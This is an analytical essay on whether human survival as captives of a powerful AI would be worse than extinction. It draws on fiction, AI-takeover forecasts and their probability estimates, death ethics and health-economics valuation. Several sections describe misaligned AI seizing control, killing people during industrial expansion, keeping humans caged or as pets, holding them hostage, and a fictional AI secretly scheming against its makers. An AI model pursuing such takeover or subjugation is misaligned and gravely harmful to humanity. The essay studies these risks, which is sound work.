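# Whether human survival in captivity could be worse than extinction

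## What exactly is being compared?

Captive survival is a hypothetical future in which a keeper confines and controls the only surviving humans, who cannot remove it. The keeper is usually a powerful artificial intelligence (AI), and the humans may be exhibits, pets or inhabitants of a closed preserve. Human extinction is the permanent end of all human life, even if other things, such as AI, continue to exist. Writers on the future of AI often list both as bad outcomes, but few have directly asked which is worse. Most of the relevant arguments come from work on fates worse than death, the effects of captivity on people and animals, the ethics of extinction, and the Cold War debate over whether annihilation would be preferable to permanent tyranny.

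### The zoo, the cage and the pet

The physicist Max Tegmark gave captive survival its best-known form in *Life 3.0* (2017), a book that describes twelve futures humanity might face depending on how AI develops. Conn (2017) summarised all twelve in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In her one-line entry for the "Zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who "feel treated like zoo animals and lament their ...". Other summaries differ in tone. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, describes a comfortable zoo with permanent confinement and nothing beyond the bare necessities. Innovation Vista, on a company blog, lists the same scenario under "friendly AI", next to futures in which a benevolent machine looks after everyone. Evidently, a future whose inhabitants lament their fate can be classed as peaceful coexistence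 if the only test is whether they are alive and fed.

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* (1969), aliens from the planet Tralfamadore kidnap Billy Pilgrim, an American optometrist who survived the firebombing of Dresden as a prisoner of war. They display him naked in a dome filled with furniture stolen from a Sears Roebuck warehouse. The air outside would kill him. Billy does not lament his captivity, and when someone in the crowd asks whether he is happy, he answers that he is about as happy as he was on Earth. His keepers later bring him a companion, the film actress Montana Wildhack, and the two have a child.

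The captives in "The Cage", the first pilot episode of *Star Trek*, take the opposite view. The Talosians, who can make other beings live inside illusions, capture the starship captain Christopher Pike. They offer him any life he can imagine if he breeds with Vina, a human woman they already hold, to produce a stock of human labourers. Pike refuses, and his first officer sets a weapon to explode and kill the captives, saying that it is wrong to create a race of humans to live as slaves. After reading the ship's records, the Talosians conclude that humans prefer death even to pleasant captivity, and they let the captives go. Vina stays because a crash left her disfigured and the illusions give her back her health and looks.

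Neither story contains quite the comparison at issue, since in both humanity survives elsewhere. If Billy died under his dome, the species would continue. The case of Pike's first officer is closer, because she is ready to sacrifice a handful of lives, including her own, to prevent a captive population, but she knows that Earth is safe.

Computer scientists were using similar images decades before Tegmark. The dog comparison comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, that he saw no limit to what machines might do, and that he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". In an earlier answer, about whether strong chess computers depressed him, he said he was rooting for the machines. People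 who quote Shannon often run the two remarks together, which makes a comment about friendship and relative ability sound like support for human subjection. Even on its own, the dog comparison can be read in different ways. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents it in the headline as a warning about superintelligent AI, but in the text as a picture of companionship, mutual love and loyalty. Shannon doubted that machines would take over, according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*.

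The line about pets has a less certain origin. Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a profile of a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute for the 20 November issue of *Life* (1970). If computers ever got control, Minsky reportedly said, people would survive at their sufferance, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The attribution is reasonable but not certain, because it rests on a reporter's record of a conversation, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". American Heritage (2001) printed a bleaker wording, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", but dated it to around 1967 without naming a source, so the *Life* version is safer to cite.

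It also contains a ranking, which Shannon's remark lacks. Darrach had just written that a computer that put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations might destroy the social order, or destroy mankind. Compared with that, becoming a pet is the lucky result. The Talosians conclude from the records of Pike's ship that humans as a species rank captivity as worse than death.

### What a verdict depends on

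The words "zoo", "pet" and "preserve" each cover futures that have little in common beyond the keeper. At least six things can vary:

- How the captives feel. Tegmark's humans lament; Billy Pilgrim gets along. A keeper could also cause pain on purpose, or drug its captives into bliss.
- What they may choose. A keeper might fix only where the boundary runs, or it might also settle meals, work, partners and the number of children. The Talosians cared most about partners.
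- What they know. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, "Protector God", the AI hides so well that many humans doubt it exists. People who have never heard of a free humanity are in a different position from people who watched it end.
- Whether they can leave or die. Captives by definition cannot remove the keeper, but it might let individuals go off alone, or let them end their lives. Where anyone may die painlessly at will, the fact that most people stay alive is some evidence about how their lives go. Where the keeper prevents suicide, their survival is no evidence at all.
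- How many there are. The figure could be a breeding pair, a village of a few thousand or ten billion.
- How long it lasts, and whether it could ever stop. A single captive generation is a small thing beside a zoo that runs for a million years.

The Zookeeper scenario, as Conn gives it, fixes how the captives feel and implies that they know what has happened to them. It leaves the other four open, so its place in a ranking depends on how they are filled in. The extremes are fairly easy to rank. If a keeper torments ten billion people for a million years and stops them from dying, it is hard to see how that could be better than an empty planet. If a keeper leaves a contented population alone inside a boundary the size of Australia, the case for preferring extinction looks weak. Most of the disagreement concerns cases in between, where the captives are healthy, fed and seldom in pain, but somebody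 else owns them. The ranking doesn't depend on what an AI would actually do with humans.

### Three senses of "worse"

"Worse than extinction" can mean worse for the captives than whatever they would otherwise have had. For people already alive when captivity begins, that may be death at that moment, and most of us have some idea of how to weigh a bad life against an early death. People born in captivity would otherwise never have existed, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be better or worse off than if they had never existed.

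"Worse" can also describe the outcome as a whole, in which case the worse future is the one an impartial observer would have more reason to regret. On most views, the observer adds up the welfare of the people in each future, but may also count other things, such as the disappearance of every human language or the indignity of the last members of a species performing for visitors. These could make a future worse without making it worse for anyone in it.

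"Worse" can also mean worse to bring about, which is a question about conduct. Someone might judge that an empty world would be better than a miserable zoo and still hold that nobody has the right to kill the people in the zoo. Pike's first officer addresses only the question of conduct when she objects that it is wrong to help create a race of slaves. She doesn't estimate how pleasant the slaves' lives would be, and they might be very pleasant, since the Talosians can provide agreeable illusions.

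One of the three claims can be true while another is false, even in ordinary cases. If every captive finds life mildly worth living, it would be odd to say that captivity is worse for them than not existing. Yet an observer who cares deeply about freedom could rank their world below an empty one, and a programmer could have a duty not to build the machine that creates it. Much confusion on this subject comes from arguing for one of these claims and then asserting another.

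### Holding the rest equal

Three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios end with no humans, and the comparison depends heavily on which of them is set against the Zookeeper scenario. In "Descendants", AIs replace humanity but allow it a graceful exit, and people come to see the machines as worthy heirs, much as parents see a gifted child. In "Self-destruction", humanity kills itself by war, plague or some other means before anyone builds a superintelligence. In "Conquerors", an AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them. Using Descendants makes extinction look better, because the exit is gentle and the AIs that remain are admirable. Using Self-destruction introduces another difference, because only the Zookeeper scenario includes a superintelligence.

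A fair comparison starts from something like Conquerors and changes as little as possible. Suppose that an AI seizes control, kills everyone except ten thousand people, and keeps the survivors captive. In one future, it lets them have children, who have children in turn. In the other, it houses them in the same way but they have no children, and the last of them dies of old age. The killing is the same in both futures, which differ only in whether there are later captive generations. Those generations may include a great many people. If ten thousand captives were replaced every thirty years for a million years, there would be more than 300 million lives. If the AI instead killed the ten thousand at the outset, the extinction future would include ten thousand more killings. That would be grave for those people, but their number is small compared with the number of possible captives.

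The machines' own civilisation must also be the same in both futures. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, told Darrach that if humans and machines could not live together without conflict, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. A person with his outlook may think that a splendid machine civilisation redeems almost any future, but it would do so equally whether humans were captive or extinct, so it doesn't affect which of the two is worse.

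A little notation makes this plain. Let *L* stand for the losses in the takeover, *M* for the value of whatever the machines go on to do, *C* for everything good or bad about there being later generations of captives, and *E* for whatever is bad about humanity's coming to an end, over and above the deaths already counted in *L*. Then:

value of captive survival = *L* + *M* + *C*

value of extinction = *L* + *M* + *E*

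Captive survival is worse than extinction exactly when *C* is lower than *E*. Adding the parts assumes that they can be assessed separately, and a critic might object that a human zoo would spoil an otherwise magnificent civilisation. *C* can include that damage, since it covers anything that the zoo's existence makes worse. The formula leaves out free human life because, although almost everyone would prefer it to both futures, that preference doesn't affect which of the two is worse.

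### Welfare and the neutral level

A large part of *C* is welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which give different accounts of how well Billy Pilgrim's life goes under the dome.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure without pain. For them, the dome matters only in how it makes Billy feel, and if he reports his feelings accurately, he is doing as well as he did at home. Desire theorists judge welfare by whether a person gets what he wants. Billy wants very little and the dome supplies most of it, so he does tolerably well. Captain Pike, who wants his ship and his crew, would do terribly in the same dome. On an objective-list theory, goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom improve a life whether or not the person cares about them. Billy has a partner and a child, and his captors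 teach him a strange theory of time, but he has no freedom and nothing to accomplish, even if he is content. A captive in constant misery would do badly on any of these theories, but they disagree about a contented one.

Billy's answer to the crowd is also only a comparison. "About as happy as on Earth" leaves open how good either period of his life was, and his years on Earth were not good. After the war he committed himself to a veterans' hospital, and he still has fits of weeping that he cannot explain. Judging whether a life is worth having at all requires a fixed point, which philosophers call the neutral level. This is the level of welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. By convention it is zero, with positive values for lives that are good on the whole and negative values for lives that are bad.

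"Captivity is bad" and "captivity is worse than extinction" are therefore different claims. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a typical free life has a welfare of 70 and a typical captive life a welfare of 20. Captivity has then lowered each person's welfare by 50 points, which is a disaster by any ordinary standard, but the captives' lives are still well above zero. Even strong evidence that captives lose a great deal is evidence only about the gap between 70 and 20, not about where zero lies.

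Getting from one claim to the other takes a further argument, which can be made in more than one way. One can argue that captive lives would fall below the neutral level. Or one can grant that they would be worth living but argue that something else about the captive future, such as the ownership, the humiliation or the permanence, is bad enough to outweigh their value. If either argument succeeds, *C* is negative. Captivity is then worse than extinction for someone who sees nothing bad in extinction beyond the deaths involved, and who therefore puts *E* at zero. But if someone thinks the end of humanity is a great evil in its own right, they put *E* far below zero, and captivity could still be the better outcome for them even if the captive lives were not worth living.

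## Why might a powerful AI keep humans, and in what condition?

How well captives would live depends largely on why the AI kept them. An AI that wanted specimens would treat people differently from one that felt mild goodwill towards them, and an AI with no interest in humans would probably keep none. Nobody has observed an AI that could take over the world, so every claim about its motives is conjecture. This includes claims with percentages attached, because the percentages are based on someone's confidence and not on measurement.

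### The price of sparing people

The usual argument that an AI takeover would kill everyone is that humans would die as a by-product of industrial growth, even if the AI bore them no malice. Once it held all the power, the AI would expand its industry as fast as it could, and in doing so would boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy or take the planet apart. The cost argument accepts this for an AI that is indifferent to humans, and is about how little an AI would need to care about them to keep them alive.

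Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developents intend), argued in an online exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that sparing humanity would mainly delay an AI, since it would have to keep the Earth liveable while it built. Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year. Delay matters to an AI that wants to expand across the universe because cosmic expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but a month's delay would lose only a very small fraction of the galaxies it could reach. He put the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting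 gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Keeping humans alive would take so few of a powerful AI's resources that almost any preference it had about them would outweigh the savings from not keeping them. Even a weak preference for or against human survival could therefore decide whether humans survive.

Ryan Greenblatt worked through the same argument in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He agrees that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. He also distinguishes several levels of generosity. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less, and scanning their brains and running their minds as software (uploading)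 would take the least, perhaps a trillionth.

A commenter on the notes illustrated the idea with numbers. Suppose an AI counts each human it kills as a loss of 1, each star humans control as a gain of 10, and each star it controls itself as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. That is far more than the solar system is worth to it, but very little compared with the billions of galaxies within reach, so it slows its expansion and lets everyone live. It never gives humans a star, because it values each star 990 more when it keeps control. Humans stay alive and possibly happy, but they get only the resources needed to keep them that way.

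Humans kept alive would probably also be guarded. One objection to sparing them is that they might build a rival superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), and killing them is easier than watching them. A participant in Christiano's exchange answered that providing several superintelligent police officers for every human would take few resources compared with feeding that human. If so, an AI has less reason to kill people, but it could also supervise all of them forever.

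The slight preference could come from training on human writing, which might leave an AI with some regard for people. Others might also offer the AI something in return for keeping humans. These could be an alien civilisation that the AI expects to meet, or distant agents with whom it cannot communicate but whose choices it can predict. Decision theorists call a bargain with such distant agents acausal trade.

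Even an AI with a small motive to spare humans might not act on it. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay to its growth a serious loss. AIs at war with each other might each fear losing to a rival that hadn't stopped to protect humans. Christiano thought this was the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI might also simply neglect to spare humans, since Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out their smallest priorities, even those that need few resources.

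### Better uses for human atoms

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think that people who hope for a fond or curious AI are picturing a human mind. They point out that chess programs win without feeling any will to win, and an AI might likewise learn everything about the world without being curious about it. If it did have something like a taste for interesting things, it could use the matter in human bodies to build minds it found far more interesting. And if humans were the most fascinating things it could imagine, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the result would probably be horrible.

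The argument about better uses is strong if an AI likes interesting minds in general, but weaker if it is attached to particular things. A museum that owns a famous ship wants to keep that ship, even if someone could make a more interesting object from its timbers. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to care about its own history in this way. They add that even an AI that did might not keep humans alive, since it could preserve their brains in amber or store a record of how their atoms were arranged. They also say that being kept as relics "would be horrible too" for humans.

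Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI would spare humans just because doing so would take little of its wealth. Leaving the Earth its sunlight might take about as small a share of a star-harvesting AI's wealth as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's, but you can't count on a billionaire to send you a couple of dollars. A reader commenting on Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay that defends the argument Yudkowsky doubts, repeats this comparison but notes that Jeff Bezos had rocket engines from Apollo 11 raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. Rich people do rescue things, but they choose which things and what happens to them afterwards. Nesov replies that many causes go unfunded because nobody could afford to fund every cause of that kind, whereas humanity as a whole is conspicuous and would take few resources to preserve.

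### How likely is a captive remnant?

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive wouldn't be enough. After allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion wipes out humanity at 15%. Killing during the takeover adds about 5%, and AIs that actively want people dead add about 4%. If misaligned AI takes over, he estimates a roughly 25% total chance of extinction and expects about half of all living people to die, on average across the possible outcomes.

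The other 75% includes futures in which people live much as they please, so it is not the chance of a human zoo. Some human zoos also fall within the 25%, because Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which he would count as extinction even though billions of people might still be living under the AI's control.

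The commenter with the numerical example accepts the calculation of the resources needed to keep humans alive, but puts the chance that an AI would have any reason to care about humans at no more than 10 to 15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. They disagree mainly about what training does to an AI's values. The commenter thinks training would instill real concern for people only if alignment work went very well, in which case there would have been no takeover.

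John Clark Levin, who published his own estimate in 2026, thinks superintelligence will probably kill either a very small share of humanity or nearly all of it. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of either extinction or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without a takeover. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. He reasons that people would resist an AI that was boiling the oceans, and that they would either stop it early or be exterminated because they were a threat. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

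Levin gives no separate figure for the survival of a tiny remnant. Grouping that outcome with extinction makes sense for most purposes, since nearly everyone dies in both, but not for deciding which is worse. His argument suggests that a captive population would start small, though the keeper could let the captives breed until there were as many as it wanted.

Christiano originally guessed that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. He has since become more alarmed about a takeover. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and warning that "Most people could die". His view has mainly changed on how soon humans might lose control. This doesn't affect the argument about the resources needed to spare humans, and "most people" is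 consistent with some being spared.

Other writers doubt that AI would subjugate anybody. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* traces the urge to dominate to natural selection, which rewards selfishness, and argues that AI systems are more like domestic animals. Breeders made dogs friendly by not breeding the ones that bit people, and companies and customers similarly select for helpful AI and weed out the dangerous kind. The article judges domestication by who controls reproduction, and it considers AI domesticated because humans still decide which systems to develop and release.

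The test also shows how the argument could fail. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, a company lets an AI called Agent-4 design its own successor. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Humans then no longer control what the machines reproduce, though natural selection played no part. Agent-4 developed its drive for knowledge and power during training, because they helped it finish its tasks. A fictional story can't prove that domestication will break down, but this one describes how AI could come to dominate without natural selection. If the sceptic is right, both captivity and extinction by AI become less likely.

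### Preserves, copies and a powerless humanity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, has warned of something close to Tegmark's zoo. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026), he thinks advanced AI could turn humanity into a protected curiosity after reshaping the world without human control. The headline changes his "could" to "will". Scientific purposes would give an AI a reason to keep humans alive, but not necessarily in comfort, since scientists keep some animals in large reserves and others in laboratory cages.

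His own scenario, AI 2027, branches in two. In the "race" branch, the company keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. The machines eventually kill off humanity, but they keep scans of human brains and engineer human-like creatures that sit in something like offices and enthusiastically approve of whatever the AI is doing. These creatures satisfy drives left over from the AI's training. Whether this is captivity or extinction depends on whether the creatures count as human. If they do, they are captives whose keeper designed them to approve of it, and it is a hard question whether engineered contentment is good for them.

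Digital copies raise a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "exotic scenarios" in which an AI occasionally runs emulations of humans in a controlled setting. In the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living, an AI kills everyone but keeps records, its probes meet aliens far out in space, and the aliens buy a copy of the records and run the humans for their own purposes. It would then be debatable whether everyone had died. Greenblatt counts uploads as survivors if they agreed to the procedure, or would be content with it on reflection. One of Nesov's readers, by contrast, says that a restored copy of him would be more like a twin brother than himself. Even if he is right, a copy's life might still go well or badly, so its welfare would matter.

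Nesov expects the mildest outcome, in which AIs take nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach and leave humanity a tiny share, perhaps the matter around one star. People there live as well as its resources allow, and superintelligent caretakers leave enough problems unsolved that people still have meaningful challenges. But people cannot grow into equals of the AIs in charge, because they will never have enough matter. Nesov calls this permanent disempowerment and treats it as the one serious loss. It is a borderline case of captive survival, because the humans direct their own lives but cannot enlarge their territory or remove the AIs that set its limits.

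Another of his readers calls this a fragile equilibrium, arguing that the AIs would let humanity die out if they valued it a little less and would share power with it if they valued it a little more. That overstates the problem. If keeping humans alive takes only a billionth of the AIs' resources, a motive strong enough to make them do it could still be far too weak to make them give away half. A further reader's objection is harder to answer. Even if the AIs want to preserve human existence, "we don't get to choose what existence means".

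### Would a keeper be cruel?

Nesov expects a mature superintelligence to treat humans well because it would want nothing from them. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, and the cheapest ways of getting it hurt the animals. A superintelligence would have no such production process to hurt humans as a side effect. It would also save little by neglecting them, since looking after them well would take only a fraction of the small share of resources already set aside for them.

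The argument works well against the idea that an indifferent AI would torment people, but an indifferent AI would let humans die. Any AI that goes to the trouble of keeping them has some interest in them, or has a customer who does, and the captives' treatment depends on what that interest is. Nesov recognises this, and says that everything depends on the AIs being aligned enough to care a little about human interests. He imagines them feeling towards us as we might feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could protect safely and with few resources. That interest is benevolent, but others are possible, and several could cause suffering that the keeper did not intend.

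An AI might keep humans for their labour. Tim Coulson, an Oxford zoologist, thinks that AI will need humans to run its data centres and build its machines, and that it might slowly domesticate them as people domesticated farm animals. Hohmann reports in *Oxford University professor predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'*, a partisan newsletter piece, that Coulson also suggested people may end up on treadmills generating electricity. The treadmills make little sense, because a person turns only part of the energy in their food into work. It is more plausible that an AI would keep humans as maintenance workers until robots can replace them. Nesov's argument doesn't apply to that period, because it concerns AIs that no longer need human labour.

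An AI might also keep humans to study them. It could learn some things only by frightening, isolating or injuring them, and it might do so even if it took no pleasure in their suffering. An AI's scientific interest in preserving humans would therefore not guarantee that it treated them well.

A less dramatic danger is that an AI keeps humans alive with as few resources as it can. Survival would take so small a share of a powerful AI's resources that a very weak preference could be enough to secure it, but the weaker the preference, the more reason the AI has to choose the version that uses the least. On Greenblatt's figures, an AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to human survival, but not a billionth, might upload people and not preserve the planet. Nesov allows that an AI willing to devote even less could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet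 archives, with the first children growing up among AIs that pretend to be the rest of society. He would answer that a superintelligence needs few resources to make people's lives good, which is probably true, but the AI would still have to want their lives to be good and not merely to continue.

The most troubling possibility may be an AI whose goals are very close to human flourishing but not the same. Soares observed in his exchange with Christiano that people who set out to preserve nature might well alter it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals, and that an AI might similarly set out to preserve humanity and end up with a facsimile. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects that if any concern for humans survived a failed alignment effort, it would nearly always take a form like crude simulated people praising the AI around the clock. An AI that wanted smiling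 faces, obedience or a faithful re-enactment of the twentieth century could also cause misery without noticing, because it wasn't measuring misery. How bad this would be depends on what, if anything, the simulated or altered people feel.

Finally, a keeper could cause suffering on purpose. An AI might hold humans hostage to pressure another agent that cared about them, and Greenblatt notes that carrying out such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. On a large enough scale this would be an s-risk, a catastrophe of suffering beyond anything in history. Levin adds that when today's AI systems have defied people, they have often lapsed into a deluded or openly malicious persona, so an AI in control might not be as coolly rational as the cost argument assumes. Greenblatt thinks that AIs would mostly drop any peculiar fixation on humans once they reflected on their values.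 He estimates an 8% chance that motives to kill people, or to do something as bad as death to them, would cause many fatalities, but he doesn't estimate how many people such motives would leave alive and suffering.

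## When is a person's life worse than no life?

Whether a captive's life is worse than no life depends on the alternative, which is death for people who were captured and never existing for people born in the zoo. Philosophers treat these as separate comparisons, and nearly all the evidence from real people concerns the comparison with death.

### What death takes away

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us, because everything good or bad for a person is an experience and the dead have none. If he was right, death can't be good for us either, and even a tormented captive would gain nothing by dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) answers him with the example of a patient before surgery. An anaesthetic gives the patient no pleasure, but it is good for him because it spares him pain. If it made him sleep through a joyous occasion, it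 would be bad for him. Thomas Nagel argued more generally in a 1970 essay that things can be good or bad for us because of what they prevent.

The deprivation account applies this to death by comparing a person's whole life if she dies now with her whole life if she doesn't. Her past is the same in both, so the difference is the total welfare of the years she would still have had. If we call that total *F*, death harms her when *F* is positive and benefits her when *F* is negative.

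The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have prospered for 25 more years and then suffered for five, her death is bad for her, because the good years outweigh the bad. If she would instead have fared badly for 25 years and then reasonably well for five, the result can be different. With invented figures of -4 for each bad year and +6 for each good one, *F* is -100 + 30 = -70, and dying at 25 is good for her. Even if a keeper promised its captives a pleasant old age, their lives would not necessarily be worth continuing.

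A good past also cannot make up for a bad future. If a woman is captured at 40 after a splendid life, *F* depends only on her years in the zoo. If the keeper later kills her, she loses only the rest of her life there. That loss may be small because she already lost her remaining decades of freedom when she was captured.

On the deprivation account, asking whether a captive's life is worse than death means comparing two possible lives of the same person, one longer than the other. This avoids comparing her welfare with that of a corpse, which the encyclopedia argues has no level of welfare, not even zero, any more than a bag of concrete has. But if she had never been conceived, there would be no shorter life to compare with the one she has.

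### Continuing a life and starting one

A life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Suppose a keeper raises a girl in a laboratory, where her welfare totals -100, and then moves her to a pleasant preserve, where the rest of her life will total +60. On the day of the move she has good reason to go on living. But her life as a whole comes to -40, and someone who had foreseen this would have had a strong reason not to create her. Conversely, a captive might have a happy childhood and then face painful experiments as an adult, so that her life was worth starting but is no longer worth continuing.

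The philosopher David Benatar separates the two questions much more sharply. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people whose lives go well. He starts from four claims: pain is bad; pleasure is good; the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it; and the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived by it. Together they give this comparison:

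| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks never existing is better than existing because it involves no pain, and the pleasure in a life is no real advantage because a person who never exists doesn't miss it. On this view, any life with some pain is worse than never existing. He argues separately that human lives contain far more bad than people notice. He thinks people who already exist may have lives worth continuing, so he doesn't conclude that everyone would be better off dead.

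McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better No Longer to Be*, reply that if Benatar's asymmetry and his low estimate of human lives are both correct, suicide is preferable to continued existence. Elizabeth Harman had already drawn a similar conclusion. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, examines two defences that Benatar offers, that death deprives people of the good things in life and that it annihilates them. The first is hard to reconcile with his pessimism, because if the years ahead hold more bad than good, *F* is negative and the deprivation account makes death a benefit. The second works only if annihilation is bad enough in itself to outweigh the suffering a person would escape.

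Other critics object to the table itself. They ask why the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, if the absence of pleasure can't be bad when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar answers that his asymmetry explains other common beliefs, including the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have reason not to create miserable people but no such reason to create happy ones.

Even if Benatar is right, his argument shows little about captivity in particular. A person who accepts it will think that breeding captives is worse for them than leaving them unborn, but will think the same about having any child, even one who will be happy and free. To show that captivity itself makes lives not worth starting, one has to set a threshold that ordinary free lives meet and argue that captive lives fall below it.

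The distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing matters because the fair comparison between captivity and extinction depends on whether later generations are born. If people born in captivity were free to end their lives and hardly any did, their lives were probably worth continuing. But by the time a person can make that choice, she has friends, habits, perhaps children, and a fear of dying, none of which was a reason to create her. A low suicide rate alone therefore would not justify a keeper's breeding programme. A very high rate would suggest that many of the lives were not worth continuing, and not worth starting either unless the earlier years had been good enough to make up for the later ones.

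Captives born in the zoo also raise a question about what counts as a deprivation. Not being a genius is not usually considered a harm, even though a person might well be better off as one, but being unable to see does seem to be a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nagel was inclined to count a missed good as a misfortune only if it was possible enough, and that he also considered not counting limits that are normal for the species. A child born inside a sealed preserve never had a real prospect of leaving, so her confinement might not be a misfortune under the first test, which is hard to believe. It probably is one under the second, since humans have not normally lived in zoos. Both tests concern what she lacks, so neither settles whether her life is worse than no life.

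### How health economists go below zero

Health economists have to put numbers on lives of this kind, because they compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. On their usual scale, a year in full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. Many describe health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Its longer version has five levels for each item, so a person's health can be written as five digits, from 11111 (no problems) to 55555 (the worst level on every item).

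In a time trade-off, people say how many healthy years they would find as good as a longer period in poor health. *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* gives the value of a health state as *x*/*t*, where *x* is the number of healthy years and *t* is the time in the state, usually ten years. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in a wheelchair gives life in a wheelchair a value of 0.7. The lowest possible answer is zero healthy years, so the method can't produce a negative value.

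An older procedure dealt with this by asking people to choose between dying at once and living for a time in the bad state. *Time trade-off* describes how those who chose death then compared it with a mixture of healthy years and years in the bad state. The resulting values can fall far below zero. If a person needs nine healthy years to make up for one bad year, the bad year must be worth -9. Researchers doubted that such a value belonged on the same scale as 0.7.

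The lead-time trade-off gives people healthy years to spend. One option is ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. The other is a shorter healthy life and then death. Suppose a person is indifferent between the first option and four healthy years. If *U* is the value of a year in the bad state, then:

4 = 10 + 10*U*

*U* = (4 - 10)/10 = -0.6

This person would give up six healthy years to avoid ten years in the state. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* used this method for states that people considered worse than being dead and the ordinary method for the rest. This combination is called the composite time trade-off. The smallest step in the study was six months, or 0.05 on the scale.

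The lead-time method can't give a state a value below -1. If a person would rather have no years at all than ten healthy years followed by ten in the state, the state scores -1, even if that person would have given up fifty healthy years to avoid it. This limit may matter little for hospital budgets, but it means the method can't distinguish severe arthritis from torture by a keeper if people would give up all ten healthy years to avoid either.

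People do use the negative part of the scale. In *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, 54% of participants doing lead-time trade-offs rated at least one state as worse than dead. Their answers were not very consistent. State 55255 is the same as 55253 but with more anxiety or depression, yet it received a higher average value (-0.147 compared with -0.4). *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that the lead-time method on its own had produced serious framing effects and that people found it difficult.

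The setting can matter as much as the symptoms. *Does context matter?* estimated how many EQ-5D states the public considers worse than death, first without background and then for a patient with three months to live and limited support. The share rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia, from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK. A value for being confined to bed may therefore not apply to someone confined in a zoo. In all this work, people were mostly judging states from descriptions.

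### What patients expect

Seriously ill people might judge better. Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2016) interviewed 180 patients in a Philadelphia hospital between July 2015 and March 2016. The patients were at least 60 and had serious illnesses such as advanced cancer. They rated a series of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

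HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that, of 180 patients, 124 (68.9%) rated incontinence of bladder and bowel as equal to or worse than death, 121 (67.2%) said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 97 (53.9%) of needing care around the clock. These figures include patients who rated the condition as equal to death, so they don't show that a majority considered any of the three worse than death. More than 70% thought that life in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

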